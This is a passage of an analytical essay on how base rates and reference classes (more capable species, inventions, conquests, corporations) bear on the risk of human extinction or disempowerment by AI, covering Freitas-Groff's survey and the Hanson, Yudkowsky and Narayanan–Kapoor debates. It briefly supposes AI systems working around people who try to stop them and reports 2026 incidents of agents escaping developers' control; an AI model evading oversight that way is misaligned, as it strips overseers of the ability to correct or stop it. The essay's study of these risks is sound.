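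For vacuum decay, Tegmark and Bostrom used the date of the earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If space were often sterilized, few regions would stay intact for that long, and nearly all observers would live on planets that had formed much earlier. To calculate this, they took an estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each time *t* after the Big Bang and multiplied it by *e*^(−*t*/*τ*), the chance that a region would still be intact if sterilizing events came on average once every *τ* years. The result doesn't depend on how long observers take to evolve, which nobody knows. If *τ* were less than 2.5 billion years, fewer than 5 percent of observers would live on a planet that formed as late as the earth. At 99.9 percent confidence, *τ* is more than 1.1 billion years.

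The physicist Adrian Kent objected that this reasoning doesn't work for most disasters. In *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* (Kent, 2005), he points out that if a danger threatens planets at a constant rate only after they form, an old planet and a young one have the same chance of lasting long enough for observers to evolve, so the date of formation gives no evidence about the danger. The argument needs a danger that existed before the planet did. Vacuum decay meets this condition, since it could have kept the earth from forming, while asteroids can destroy only planets that already exist. Kent's objection therefore least affects vacuum decay, the case for which Tegmark and Bostrom most needed the argument.

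Thomas thinks the indirect approach was unnecessary. The region of space around the earth has lasted 13.7 billion years, and treating this as ordinary evidence gives a minimum of about 4.5 billion years at 95 percent confidence. This is more reassuring than 2.5 billion. Tegmark and Bostrom warn that their limits don't generally apply to man-made disasters, such as nuclear war or engineered germs.

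### Evidence that avoids the problem

Someone who is unsure about the anthropic shadow can rely on evidence that people would have found whether or not their own planet had been lucky. Astronomers can count the asteroids near the earth and measure how often stars explode in other galaxies. They can also study past impacts on the moon, where craters last much longer than on the earth. Ćirković and colleagues caution that scientists can't yet date many of the moon's craters precisely, and that most of the large ones formed during an unusually violent period about 4 billion years ago.

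Smaller disasters are also useful evidence, because they leave survivors. Small asteroids hit the earth often enough to show roughly how much rarer the larger ones should be. This estimate assumes that the pattern continues at sizes nobody could have survived and that the rate of impacts has not changed much.

If a near miss really could have killed everyone, survivors will tend to find fewer such incidents in their past than the true risk would produce, just as they find fewer eruptions. But near misses are also evidence of how deadly such incidents are. In Ćirković and colleagues' general model, survivors who find no disasters in their past learn nothing about how often a disaster would be fatal. Survivors who find several have reason to think that such disasters usually aren't fatal.

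The fate of other species provides a further check, because the extinction of a species such as the mammoth, unlike human extinction, leaves people alive to study it. This record is still somewhat biased, because an event that killed all mammals would have killed humanity's ancestors too.

### What this means for the argument from survival

The dispute matters most for very long records. Suppose someone initially thinks the natural risk of extinction is equally likely to be 1 percent or 0.01 percent per century. If survival counts as ordinary evidence, surviving 2,000 centuries favors the lower figure by about 440 million to one. If observers could only ever find that they had survived, the two figures remain equally likely, and she has to turn to asteroid counts and the fate of other species.

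Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall considered this worry when they calculated their limits on natural risk. If a species must survive 200,000 years before it can study its own past, every species that studies its past will find that it has survived at least that long. In the most extreme version of their model, this record provides no information about the risk. Thomas replies that the 200,000 years are still good evidence that the extinction rate is low, even if any observer was certain to find them. In his calculation, requiring this long wait changes the probability of the evidence by the same factor at every level of risk, so the original limits don't change.

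Whether one accepts the anthropic shadow matters much less for dangers that began recently. If the yearly risk is either 0.1 percent or 1 percent, and both are equally likely at first, eighty-one safe years since 1945 raise the probability of the lower risk only from one half to about two-thirds. If the threat would kill everyone, someone who fully accepts the shadow would leave that probability at one half, so neither view gives much reason to be confident that the threat is small.

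The shadow has even less effect on the record of nuclear peace, because a nuclear war would probably leave survivors. If only one war in a thousand would kill everyone, then by the formula in *Anthropic Shadow*, a 50 percent chance of war would look to survivors like a 49.97 percent chance. The fact that the dead can't report a war is therefore no reason to dismiss the long peace as evidence, although the peace may be weak evidence for other reasons.

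Even if Thomas is right, his argument does little to help skeptics of AI catastrophe. Ćirković and colleagues list artificial intelligence among the man-made risks, and say that little can generally be learned about these from the statistics of deep history. If Thomas is wrong, the anthropic shadow removes a reason to think the risk of extinction is low, but doesn't give those who fear it a reason to think the risk is high.

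## Which past events advanced AI should be compared with

People who agree about what humanity's survival shows can still disagree about AI, because they compare it with different past events. A skeptic says that no new technology has ever ended humanity. Someone worried about AI answers that more intelligent kinds of human have repeatedly replaced less intelligent ones.

Scott Alexander (2023), in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, gets very different base rates from two reference classes. About a hundred major inventions have appeared since agriculture and none has killed everyone, so the base rate is about 0 percent. Early human species have also given rise to more intelligent ones about a dozen times, as *Homo habilis* did to *Homo erectus*, and by his count the successor wiped out its predecessor every time, so the base rate is about 100 percent. Laplace's rule hardly narrows the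 gap, giving about 1 percent (1/102) for the inventions and about 93 percent (13/14) for the successors.

This kind of dispute, called reference-class tennis, can have more than two sides. Yudkowsky (2010), in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, describes one writer who classed the idea of self-improving AI with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which have never come true, and another who classed it with the invention of farming. Yudkowsky would choose the origin of life. He adds that each side will be able to claim the right class afterward. If nothing much happens, people will say that AI resembled the prophecy in the Book of Daniel, and if the whole economy speeds up, they will say it resembled farming. A comment in *contrarianism and reference class forecasting*, a forum thread from 2009, suggests that so many disputes end this way because people often reach a judgment by intuition,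 then point to cases that look similar when they have to explain it to somebody else.

Alexander puts the chance of extinction from AI at 33 percent, but he doesn't derive that figure from early humans. He argues that anyone who relies on a base rate has to justify choosing it over the alternatives. The count of successor species would need a good argument, because when one species gradually evolves into another, the older one disappears without being killed off. Neanderthals are a closer parallel because they lived at the same time as modern humans, but the two groups interbred, and a changing climate may also have hurt the Neanderthals. If modern humans wiped out only one of about 18 other species in the genus, the rate is less than 6 percent instead of 100 percent.

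### A survey of the candidates

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), the economist Zach Freitas-Groff collected figures for six reference classes instead of defending one. To estimate the chance of extinction, he looked at how often something comparable had happened in each class. For what he calls takeover, he looked at the share of resources that a newcomer had captured or, with inventions, how often a major one had transformed society. The table gives his weighted averages for the first fifty years of superhuman AI.

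| Class | Extinction | Share of resources, or chance of transformation |
|---|---|---|
| More capable species | 6.69% | 5.99% |
| Inventions | 3.94% | 13.67% |
| Defective products | 2.29% | Not estimated |
| AI systems so far | 0.072% | 30.5% |
| Known extinction threats | 0.0054% | Not estimated |
| Corporations and states | Not estimated | 20% |

From all this, Freitas-Groff estimates that the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2070 is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. He also estimates that AI would control between 5 and 60 percent of humanity's present resources, with averages of about 16 to 26 percent. The second range is not an estimate of disempowerment, because AI could control resources on people's behalf. He expects the combined risk of extinction and permanent disempowerment to fall between the two ranges.

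He gave the most weight to the species class, then to known threats, and far less to everything else. Within each class he began with equal weights, reduced them for estimates that largely repeated one another, and sometimes gave more weight to an estimate he found especially convincing. The species class also contributes the most to the result. If it had half the total weight, it would account for 3.3 percentage points of his overall average of 3.75 percent.

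That average is an arithmetic mean. He also gives a geometric mean of 0.032 percent, which is over a hundred times lower. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product, so one very small number lowers it a lot. For example, 10 percent and 0.001 percent have an arithmetic mean of 5 percent and a geometric mean of 0.1 percent. The geometric mean can be a sensible way to combine several people's guesses at the same quantity. But a forecaster who thinks the true rate is equally likely to be 10 percent or 0.001 percent should give the event a 5 percent probability, so the arithmetic mean is the right one for someone unsure which reference class fits.

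Freitas-Groff calls the survey rough and non-academic, and some of its numbers are inconsistent. It gives 30.5 percent for AI's share of the economy, but the lowest of the seven estimates listed for that share is 52 percent. The average for species is 8.2 percent in the detailed section and 6.7 percent in the summary. The survey is better for comparing orders of magnitude than for exact figures.

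### The arrival of a more capable species

People who worry about AI often make the comparison with species. Nick Bostrom has pointed out that gorillas are stronger than people, yet their fate now depends more on us than on them. He argues that humanity's fate might come to depend on a superintelligent machine in the same way.

Freitas-Groff started with the extinctions of large animals, such as mammoths, after people spread around the world. About half of the large-animal species and two-thirds of the genera died out. He added a projection that 16 percent of mammal species will be extinct within a century. He then divided these figures by the number of intelligent species, because other apes and primates also have large frontal lobes and some use tools. As far as he knows, none of them has wiped out another species. The table shows how much the answer depends on which animals count as intelligent.

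| Species lost | Humans only | Divided by 8 great apes | Divided by 450 primates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large animals, after people arrived | 50% | 6.25% | 0.11% |
| Large and medium-sized mammals, after people arrived | 34% | 4.3% | 0.08% |
| All mammals, projected over 100 years | 16% | 2.0% | 0.04% |

The case for dividing is that being the more intelligent species is not enough to threaten the others. Freitas-Groff quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who observes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. The case against dividing is that people worry about AI because it might become better than everyone else at nearly everything, and humans are the only primates who have ever had that advantage over other animals. Freitas-Groff grants that the exceptional species is probably also the most intelligent one, which could make the danger from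 AI larger than the undivided figures suggest. The estimate in the last column is 450 times lower than the one in the first, although it uses no new facts about AI or extinction.

He also included mammals that people have introduced to islands. They aren't necessarily more intelligent than the local animals, but they have abilities the local animals have never faced. Each new predator raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, while plant-eating mammals did not raise it.

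People took tens of thousands of years to kill off the large animals, so at that pace an AI would cause no extinctions in its first fifty years. Freitas-Groff gave some weight to this possibility and the rest to measuring time by the amount of computation instead of by the calendar, assuming that AI will do far more thinking in a year than early humans did. Fifty years would then be long enough for the whole effect.

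In the Americas and Australia, where people arrived suddenly, 62 to 80 percent of the large animals died out, compared with 11 to 26 percent in Africa and Eurasia, where animals had lived alongside humans and their ancestors for much longer. If the comparison holds, an AI that appears suddenly would be several times as dangerous as one that develops gradually while people adapt to it.

However, large animals were unusually vulnerable because they bred slowly and many lived in only one region. More than eight billion people live across the world, so in this respect humans are more like rats, which have thrived. People also design and train AI, whereas mammoths had no influence over what people would be like. The species record may therefore be a better guide to disempowerment than to extinction. Gorillas are still alive, but they have no control over whether people leave them a forest to live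 in. By one measure that Freitas-Groff uses, wildlife populations have fallen by an average of 69 percent since 1970, though most of the species survived.

### Inventions

Skeptics usually prefer the class of inventions, and AI obviously belongs to it. Freitas-Groff went through Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions and picked out those he could imagine leading to something like extinction. None had, so he used the Jeffreys prior, which gives a probability of 0.5/(*n* + 1) that the next such invention will cause extinction after *n* have not.

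If the inventions are sorted into ten broad categories, the formula gives a 0.5/11, or 4.5 percent, chance of catastrophe in the first ten years after a new one appears. If they are counted individually, there are about ninety, and the same formula gives about 0.5 percent. Both calculations use the same history, so the roughly ninefold difference comes only from how the inventions are grouped.

The prior matters just as much. The record contains no extinctions, so the estimate is proportional to the half of an imaginary catastrophe that the Jeffreys prior adds. A forecaster who thought extinction much less likely beforehand might instead add one-twentieth of a catastrophe and nineteen-twentieths of a safe case, and would get 0.05/11, or about 0.45 percent, from the same ten categories. The record can't show which prior is better, because at 99 percent confidence ten safe categories rule out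 only a rate above 37 percent, and ninety safe inventions rule out only a rate above about 5 percent.

For this reason, Freitas-Groff suggests treating the extinction figure for inventions as roughly an upper bound. His figure for transformation is less sensitive to the prior because he could count inventions that have transformed the world.

### Alleged extinction threats

One can also compare AI with other proposed causes of human extinction. Freitas-Groff used only threats that had a partly empirical estimate. Astronomers know roughly how often large asteroids hit the earth and stars explode nearby. For biological attacks, he used a study that fitted a power law to past attacks, which assumes that attacks become rarer at a regular rate as the death toll rises, and extended the curve to eight billion deaths. This gave the highest figure in the class, about 1 in 90,000 a year for bioterrorism,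 or 0.056 percent over fifty years. Other estimates covered nuclear war, climate change and nanotechnology. The average was 0.0054 percent.

These figures come from models rather than observed frequencies, since none of the threats has ever caused human extinction. The one for bioterrorism comes from extending a curve far beyond any past attack. But the figures do reflect how hard it is to kill everyone, which any cause of extinction would have to do.

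Freitas-Groff thinks that 0.0054 percent is too low for AI, mainly because AI might pursue a goal and overcome obstacles to it, while an asteroid doesn't look for survivors. But he says the figure might also be too high, because scientists have closely examined threats such as asteroids and confirmed that most could in principle be deadly enough, whereas the case for AI rests more on argument.

### AI so far, and faulty products

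There is very little evidence about extinction in the record of AI systems built so far, even though they seem like the natural reference class. Freitas-Groff searched a public database of AI incidents and found at most a few dozen that involved deaths, and more reasonably fewer than ten. He tried to extrapolate from these to the yearly probability of an incident that kills eight billion people. The result was effectively zero with a bell-shaped distribution and as high as 1 in 10,000 with a Pareto distribution, which allows for rare and enormous events. No distribution he tried passed a statistical test of how well it fitted the data.

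The data on product defects are good, but they concern the wrong kind of failure. American manufacturers recall more than half of car models at some point within fifty years, and drug companies withdraw about 1.4 percent of new drugs for safety reasons. A faulty brake can kill the people in the car and a few others nearby. Recall rates don't measure how often a serious defect in a superhuman AI would cause extinction, unless any such defect would automatically be catastrophic.

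### Corporations and states

A large company can do things that no individual could plan or carry out, and some people regard companies and governments as an existing form of superhuman intelligence. Freitas-Groff looked at how much they control. American government spending equals about 44 percent of the country's output, and companies hold roughly half of the world's assets. He gives an average of 20 percent for an AI's first fifty years, after allowing for the chance that it gains power slowly.

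The economist Robin Hanson finds the comparison with large organizations reassuring. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes him as saying that they are "in effect 'super-intelligences'" compared with individuals, and that competition among them mostly keeps them under control. He expects the same of businesses run by AI. Some would suffer the equivalent of a coup, but he thinks people as a whole would do fine as long as each business was a small part of the economy. He also sees little point in trying to solve the problem early, since nobody in 1500 could have worked out how to control a twentieth-century company.

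*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* replies that AI will be far more intelligent than any organization of people, so the difficulty of controlling an organization is a poor guide to the difficulty of controlling AI. Organizations also consist of people, who can refuse orders, leak documents or quit. A government that wants to harm its whole population needs many of those people to help. Freitas-Groff says this makes it hard even to separate an organization's resources from those of its members. Organizations are most useful as a comparison for a world with many competing AI systems that still depend on human workers, and much less useful for a world where AI runs the factories and power stations.

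### Economic revolutions

Hanson prefers to compare advanced AI with the arrival of farming and industry. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he divides human history into eras of fairly steady growth. The hunter-gatherer population doubled about every 250,000 years. Farming began about 10,000 years ago, and the farming population doubled about every 900 years, some 250 times as fast. World output now doubles about every 15 years, 60 times as fast as in the farming era. Each transition took much less time than a single doubling in the era before it.

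If another such change comes and again speeds up growth 60- to 250-fold, the economy will double every three weeks to three months. (Hanson's article says a week to a month, but 15 years divided by 250 is about 22 days, and divided by 60 is about 91 days.) Hanson argues that only something affecting the whole economy could cause such a change, and that machines able to do most human mental work are the most likely cause because wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries. He also notes that the economy doubled nine times in the hunting era, seven times in the farming era and ten times so far in the industrial era, so the next change may be overdue.

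Holtz, in *All of Brian Holtz's Comments + Replies*, doubts that Hanson's two changes belong to a series at all and suspects that people call them phase shifts to convince themselves that a simple law explains them. Ege Erdil answers that nobody can assume the present growth rate will last forever either, and that any forecast of the next change needs some model. That is a fair defense of using Hanson's series to allow for the possibility of another change, but two examples are too few to forecast its size reliably.

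The series gives no base rate for extinction. Hanson bases his optimism instead on the observation that few differences between people lead to war. Tall people, for example, do not murder short people in their sleep, because they trade with, befriend and marry them. Wars happen between largely separate nations and ethnic groups, so he thinks robots well integrated into the economy would be unlikely to exterminate us. He does expect that most people might be unable to live on their wages, and that owners of land or businesses would become very rich.

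Hanson's eras describe how humanity did as a whole, so they leave out which groups lost. In *Flexible Law Wins*, he says that earlier changes were uneven because some places gained an advantage by being first. Farmers pushed foragers off much of the best land. *Phase Shifts*, a blog post about Hanson's theory, notes that the move to industry coincided with conquest by the most advanced societies. In an economy that doubles every month, humans could be displaced as the foragers were.

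### Conquest

Conquest by a better-equipped society is the closest human precedent for disempowerment. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. He had many thousands of local allies, and smallpox killed a large part of the population. The role of smallpox weakens the comparison, because an AI wouldn't carry a disease by accident, but the alliances strengthen it, because they show that a small force can win by exploiting divisions among the people it attacks.

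The Aztecs lost their state but did not die out, and more than a million people speak their language today. Freitas-Groff considered using the disappearance of indigenous peoples as evidence about extinction, citing a projection that 90 percent of minority languages will vanish. He left it out because much of that loss reflects assimilation rather than death. That was the right decision for estimating extinction, but a people that survives by adopting its conquerors' language and laws is an example of disempowerment.

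Anyone who wants a rate would have to include the meetings between unequal societies that did not end in conquest. Ethiopia defeated an Italian invasion in 1896, and Japan industrialized quickly enough to stay independent. No such count appears in the debate. Even with one, people could draw opposite conclusions, because the average of past contacts would be alarming but the trend would be reassuring. In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, Hanson calls past contacts between societies the obvious guide to a meeting with aliens. Yudkowsky asks why one shouldn't instead plot how contacts have become more peaceful as technology has advanced, and extend the line to extremely peaceful aliens.

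### Giving weight to more than one class

A forecaster who can't decide between two classes doesn't have to choose. She can give each a weight equal to her confidence that it is the right guide, multiply it by the rate in that class, and add the results. Someone who is 90 percent confident in known extinction threats and gives the other 10 percent to more capable species would calculate

0.9 × 0.0054% + 0.1 × 6.69% = 0.67%

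More than 99 percent of this total comes from the species class, which she thinks is probably the wrong one. Setting the rate for known threats to zero would barely change her estimate, while cutting the weight on that class from 10 to 1 percent would lower it to about 0.07 percent.

This is a serious problem for skeptics who rely on a class with a very low rate. To keep the total under 0.01 percent, they would have to give the species class a weight of at most about 1 in 1,450. It's hard to be so sure that a machine more capable than people is nothing like a more capable species.

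But people can abuse the same arithmetic. Giving 1 percent of the weight to Alexander's dozen successor species, with their rate of 100 percent, adds one percentage point to the estimate. Anybody can think up an alarming class, and it can dominate the total even at a small weight, so the weight has to reflect a real chance that the class is the right comparison.

Weighting the classes also lets the forecaster use evidence about AI. Suppose researchers find that AI systems reliably work around people who try to stop them, and suppose this finding is ten times as probable if AI resembles a new species as if it resembles an asteroid or a germ. Her odds on the species class would go from 1:9 to 10:9, and her estimated probability of extinction would rise from 0.67 percent to about 3.5 percent, even though neither base rate had changed.

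### Rules for choosing

One rule is to prefer the class whose outcomes have causes most similar to those an AI catastrophe would have. By this rule, species, corporations and conquests are better comparisons than car recalls and asteroids, because they involve one party gaining power over another. The species comparison is still imperfect, because hunting and disease killed many of the animals. Freitas-Groff answers that hunting and disease were part of how a species spread and used what it needed without regard for its neighbors, which is also the worry about AI.

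To apply this rule, though, someone has to know how AI would cause harm, and that requires a theory of AI. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* illustrates this by asking whether one 100-megaton bomb dropped on New York would kill everyone on earth. Nobody would use Hanson's growth eras to answer that, even though the explosion would disrupt the economy much faster than any past change did. People know the eras are irrelevant because they already understand bombs. Choosing a reference class by its causes therefore depends on the inside view that base rates were supposed to replace, or at least precede.

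A second rule is to prefer classes with many cases, which favors inventions over economic revolutions. But the number of cases is easy to inflate, as Freitas-Groff's ten categories and ninety inventions show, and more cases help only if they are separate tests of the same danger.

Forecasters could also choose the class before they know what rate it will give. This would prevent the most obvious cheating, but everyone already knows that no invention has killed humanity and that mammoths are extinct. Freitas-Groff was surprised by how much higher his figures for takeover were than his figures for extinction, which suggests that he did not pick the classes to get that result. He still made many choices knowing the outcomes, including which inventions to count as having seemed threatening. Forecasters could do better by writing down a criterion, such as every first meeting between societies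 with a given gap in weapons, and having somebody with no stake in the AI debate compile the list. This seems feasible for conquests and invasive species.

The last resort is to average all the classes. *Multitudinous outside views* rejects the assumption that there is one correct outside view, and also criticizes people who use a class that works badly because they can't find a better one. An equal average of Freitas-Groff's five extinction classes is 2.6 percent. Without defective products and existing AI systems, the classes he found least informative, it is 3.5 percent. Both are close to his own weighted average of 3.75 percent. But an equal average also depends on how many classes there are. With those two classes still left out, if the known threats were split into ten classes, with asteroids in one and supernovas in another, and each had the same low rate, the average of the resulting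 twelve classes would fall to 0.9 percent.

Similarity of causes is the most defensible of these rules, because classes that have nothing to do with AI can satisfy the others. It should come first, and the number of cases should then determine how much confidence to put in the rate. By that standard, species and conquests deserve more weight than skeptics usually give them, but the resulting percentages are not very reliable because the cases are few and the counts are doubtful.

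### Balls from the same barrel

Yudkowsky doubts that comparisons between advanced AI and past events deserve the authority of the outside view. He accepts the experiments that support the method. In one, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it, which was when they said they usually finished such work. The method works there because the next essay differs from past essays no more than they differ from each other.

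He argues that AI differs too much from past cases. A steam engine and a telephone have little in common, but both do only what people set them to do, while an advanced AI might make and carry out its own plans. AI also differs from *Homo erectus*, which nobody designed and which could not copy itself in seconds. When a new case differs from the members of a class more than they differ from one another, their record is only an analogy, and analogies are easy to cherry-pick. Yudkowsky had made this complaint in a 2005 mailing-list post. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, he wrote that an outside view is available when a person can look up what happened the last dozen times someone tried much the same thing. If people have to decide which instances are relevant, they will tend to remember the ones that suit their thesis. He would rather reason about how a self-improving AI would work and accept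 that the predictions will be vague.

Hanson replied that he had never tried to end the discussion with a base rate. He argued that everyone who forecasts something new uses abstractions that leave out detail, that Yudkowsky's are "intelligence" and "self-improving", and that people should ask how well those abstractions have worked for others. That's a good question, and the early record is poor, since I. J. Good used much the same ideas when he expected an ultraintelligent machine before 2000. But that record doesn't show that farming is a close match for AI.

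Freitas-Groff finds the complaint about reference-class tennis "informative but not all that damning". He treats base rates as a starting point and thinks the spread of results is useful even if no single class is right. Some classes are more plausible than others, and comparing them shows which ones a person must rely on to reach a high or a low number. In his survey, only the fate of the large animals, without any division among apes or primates, gives a chance of extinction in the middle or upper double digits. Someone who puts the risk at 70 percent therefore needs either that comparison or strong evidence about AI itself, while an estimate of one in a million requires giving almost no weight to comparisons with either species or inventions.

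This reply justifies making the survey, but the spread is not a margin of error, because it depends on which classes one researcher thought to include. If advanced AI differs from all of them in the same important way, the true risk could lie above or below the whole range, and adding more classes that differ from AI in that way would not bring the estimate closer to it.

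## Whether an unprecedented technology escapes base rates

People who worry about AI often answer historical comparisons by saying that AI is unprecedented, so no record of past events can show that it is safe. Skeptics tend to hear this as an excuse for ignoring the record. Whether the skeptics are right depends on what "unprecedented" means, and people use the word in at least three ways.

### Three meanings of "unprecedented"

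Almost everything people forecast is unprecedented in the sense that the particular event has never happened before. A newly minted coin has never been tossed, but it will land heads about half the time. A drug about to enter its first human trial has no track record in people, but it will probably fail, because about nine in ten such drugs never reach the market. Being new doesn't make these forecasts less reliable, because the coin and the drug resemble earlier ones in whatever determines the outcome.

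An event can also differ from earlier cases in the causes that matter. An insurer predicts a driver's accidents from the record of similar drivers. That record is a poor guide to driverless cars, which never get drunk or tired but might all make the same mistake after a faulty software update. Part of the record still applies, such as how badly people are injured in a crash at a given speed.

Finally, an event may lie outside every usable class, meaning that no set of past cases both has similar causes and is large enough to give a rate. Only this would leave a forecaster with no base rate at all, and it is much harder to show. Someone who proves that AI is unlike the steam engine may still have to use another class, such as the record of more capable species, for which Freitas-Groff estimated a higher extinction risk than for inventions.

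Human extinction caused by AI has never happened. People disagree about whether its causes would be new and, if so, whether any comparison is still useful.

### Greece and the euro

Skeptics reply that everything looks unique up close. An essay from the technology publisher O'Reilly compares the idea that AI is unprecedented to a map, and raises the question of what follows if the map is wrong.

Philip Tetlock's example is from 2015, when Greece seemed about to become the first country to leave the euro. He pointed out that a Greek exit could also count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion, all of which have happened many times. In *Lessons for Greece*, the economist Carmen Reinhart (2015) looked at forced conversions since 1982. Jones (2015), writing for the World Economic Forum, cited a count of more than 70 currency union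 break-ups since 1945 and concluded that economies usually recover from them.

Those 70 cases are some guide to what would have happened after an exit, although only three involved countries about as developed as Greece. They can't be used to estimate the chance of an exit, because the list leaves out the currency unions that held together. A reference class that helps answer one question about an event may therefore not help with another.

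Detailed reasoning about the euro didn't do obviously better. In Fortune's *Blame Europe's slack politicians for paving the path of a Grexit* (2015), a Berkeley economist recalled that almost ten years earlier he had compared the costs and benefits of leaving the euro and called the chance that a country would leave vanishingly small. With Greece close to default, he asked where his prediction had gone wrong, but Greece ended up staying in the euro.

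Skeptics have in mind a mistake investors make during booms, when they say "this time is different" to explain why the old limits on prices or debt no longer apply. Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff made the phrase the title of their 2009 history of eight centuries of financial crises. That history is a good reason to distrust anyone who claims an exemption from past patterns, but it comes from a field with hundreds of past crises, most of which involved too much debt. People can also trust a record too much. Before 2008, many American lenders assumed house prices would not fall much nationwide because they had not done so since the 1930s, although lending had changed a great deal since then.

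### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against the numbers

The most thorough argument that human extinction from AI lies outside every usable reference class comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists who doubt the danger. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) starts from the principle that a government must be able to justify restricting people's freedom. A probability estimate alone doesn't provide that justification, so they ask what could support such an estimate.

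Past cases could support an estimate of the risk of extinction from AI if they were similar enough. A coin's past tosses are an excellent guide to the odds of the next toss. Estimates of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20 percent depending on the data chosen, which is accurate enough for an insurer. The right reference class is much less clear for a Greek exit from the euro, and Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction from AI is far more unusual than that. People have proposed animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor say none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

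A reliable theory could also support a probability. Scientists can estimate the probability of an asteroid catastrophe by extrapolating from small impacts and using data from nuclear tests to calculate how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin harvests. For AI, some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level intelligence would need by comparing it with the brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this much less reliable than the asteroid calculation. The estimate also does not show whether people would stay in control.

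Without similar cases or a theory, a forecaster can only guess. In the 2022 tournament on existential risks, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates ran from 0.25 to 12 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor say the participants' written explanations contained the same kind of speculation as any conversation about superintelligence. One idea was that an AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

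Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can measure skill at estimating very small risks, so a proven record doesn't show that a forecaster can estimate them well. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, answering questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability. G does too, except that he never goes below 1 percent, even for a one-in-a-million event. F is clearly better, but G's habit affects only one question in a hundred and hurts his score very little each time. F and G would need to make on the order of a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and a trillion under another, for F to have a 95 percent chance of scoring higher.

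These figures are so large because F and G answer different questions, so luck obscures the small difference in skill. If they answered the same questions, their scores would differ only where the true probability was below 1 percent, and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough to tell them apart. About 1,000 of those would concern events that rare, so a tournament limited to such events could distinguish G from F with little more than 1,000 questions. But detecting a forecaster who never went below 1 in 10,000 would take over 100,000 questions about events even rarer than that. Skill at forecasting other rare events also might not carry over to AI.

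Narayanan and Kapoor then list pressures that may inflate the estimates:

- People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and their colleagues reinforce the belief.
- Among people who work on AI safety, a high estimate can be a sign of commitment.
- People who already worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting.
- One scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero to an event that happens, so an unsure forecaster does better to stay near the top of her range.

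The scoring rule distorts forecasts less than this suggests, because an unsure forecaster still gets her best expected score by reporting the average of the risks she considers possible, weighted by how likely she thinks each is.

If this argument works, it also undercuts confident low estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor say that even the superforecasters' median of 0.38 percent may be a vast overestimate, but by their reasoning it could also be a vast underestimate. They acknowledge that forecasters may have reasons to guess too low, but set these aside because people use high estimates to justify restrictions.

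### Uncertainty in both directions

A reader who commented on their essay agreed that the forecasts are unreliable, but asked how the authors could then be confident that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. They want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and he thought the policies should also help if the risk is high. He is right that the conclusion goes beyond the argument, because calling a precaution unnecessary requires some idea of how large the danger is.

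Another reader pointed out that an estimate of AI risk can either include or leave out the effect of people's efforts to reduce it. If people were certain to deflect an approaching asteroid, the chance of an impact would be about zero, but cancelling the deflection for that reason would be foolish. One can estimate the risk from an asteroid as if nobody acted, but AI has no such baseline, because companies try to make their systems controllable as part of making them useful. Two people who put the risk at 5 and 20 percent may therefore disagree only about how much safety work to expect.

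Forecasters defend the numbers on different grounds. Calling a risk "negligible" already gives a rough probability, but readers will interpret the word differently. Numbers also show when opinion is changing. In mid-December 2021, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 34 percent chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. Their estimate rose to 45 percent by January 28 and 70 percent on February 11, while some newspapers were still publishing articles saying Russia would not invade. The invasion began on February 24. But this question had a deadline and a recent precedent, since Russia had seized Crimea only eight years earlier. The example is a good argument for stating probabilities, but it doesn't show that anyone can estimate the chance of extinction accurately.

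### What Narayanan and Kapoor said next

*AI as Normal Technology*, a longer essay the two published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, gives no probability for catastrophe. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI acts against its developers' intentions with disastrous results, a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could settle the matter. Their example is an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2 percent chance of hitting the earth in 2032. Better measurements later resolved the question. They contrast this with nuclear war, where more observation would not remove much of the uncertainty.

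The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects to setting up a category of speculative risks and then giving it low priority. The asteroid example supports this objection, since astronomers took the 2 percent estimate seriously even though the true answer might have been zero, and kept measuring until they knew.

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI does good or harm only when people put it to use, which takes time and gives society many chances to intervene. They explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that they are not sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones and calling AI normal. Their argument relies on a theory of how technology spreads rather than on a base rate, so it holds only if that theory is right about AI. They also wrote that keeping AI under control did not seem particularly hard.

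In the summer of 2026, AI agents escaped their developers' control in several incidents. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admit that they gave too little attention to dangers that arise while companies are still developing and testing a system. They also admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they underestimated how fast AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity. They now say that controlling agents is not a solved problem, but they think the incidents support their view that bad behavior will become obvious well before AI can do serious harm.

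### The safe uncertainty fallacy

The economist Tyler Cowen (2023) observes in *There Is No Turning Back on AI* that when the printing press and fossil fuels were new, nobody had much idea of the changes they would bring. He recommends "radical agnosticism" about AI, treating every specific scenario as fairly unlikely. He also suspects that people argue themselves into pessimism because it is easier to describe how everything could be destroyed than how it could all hold together.

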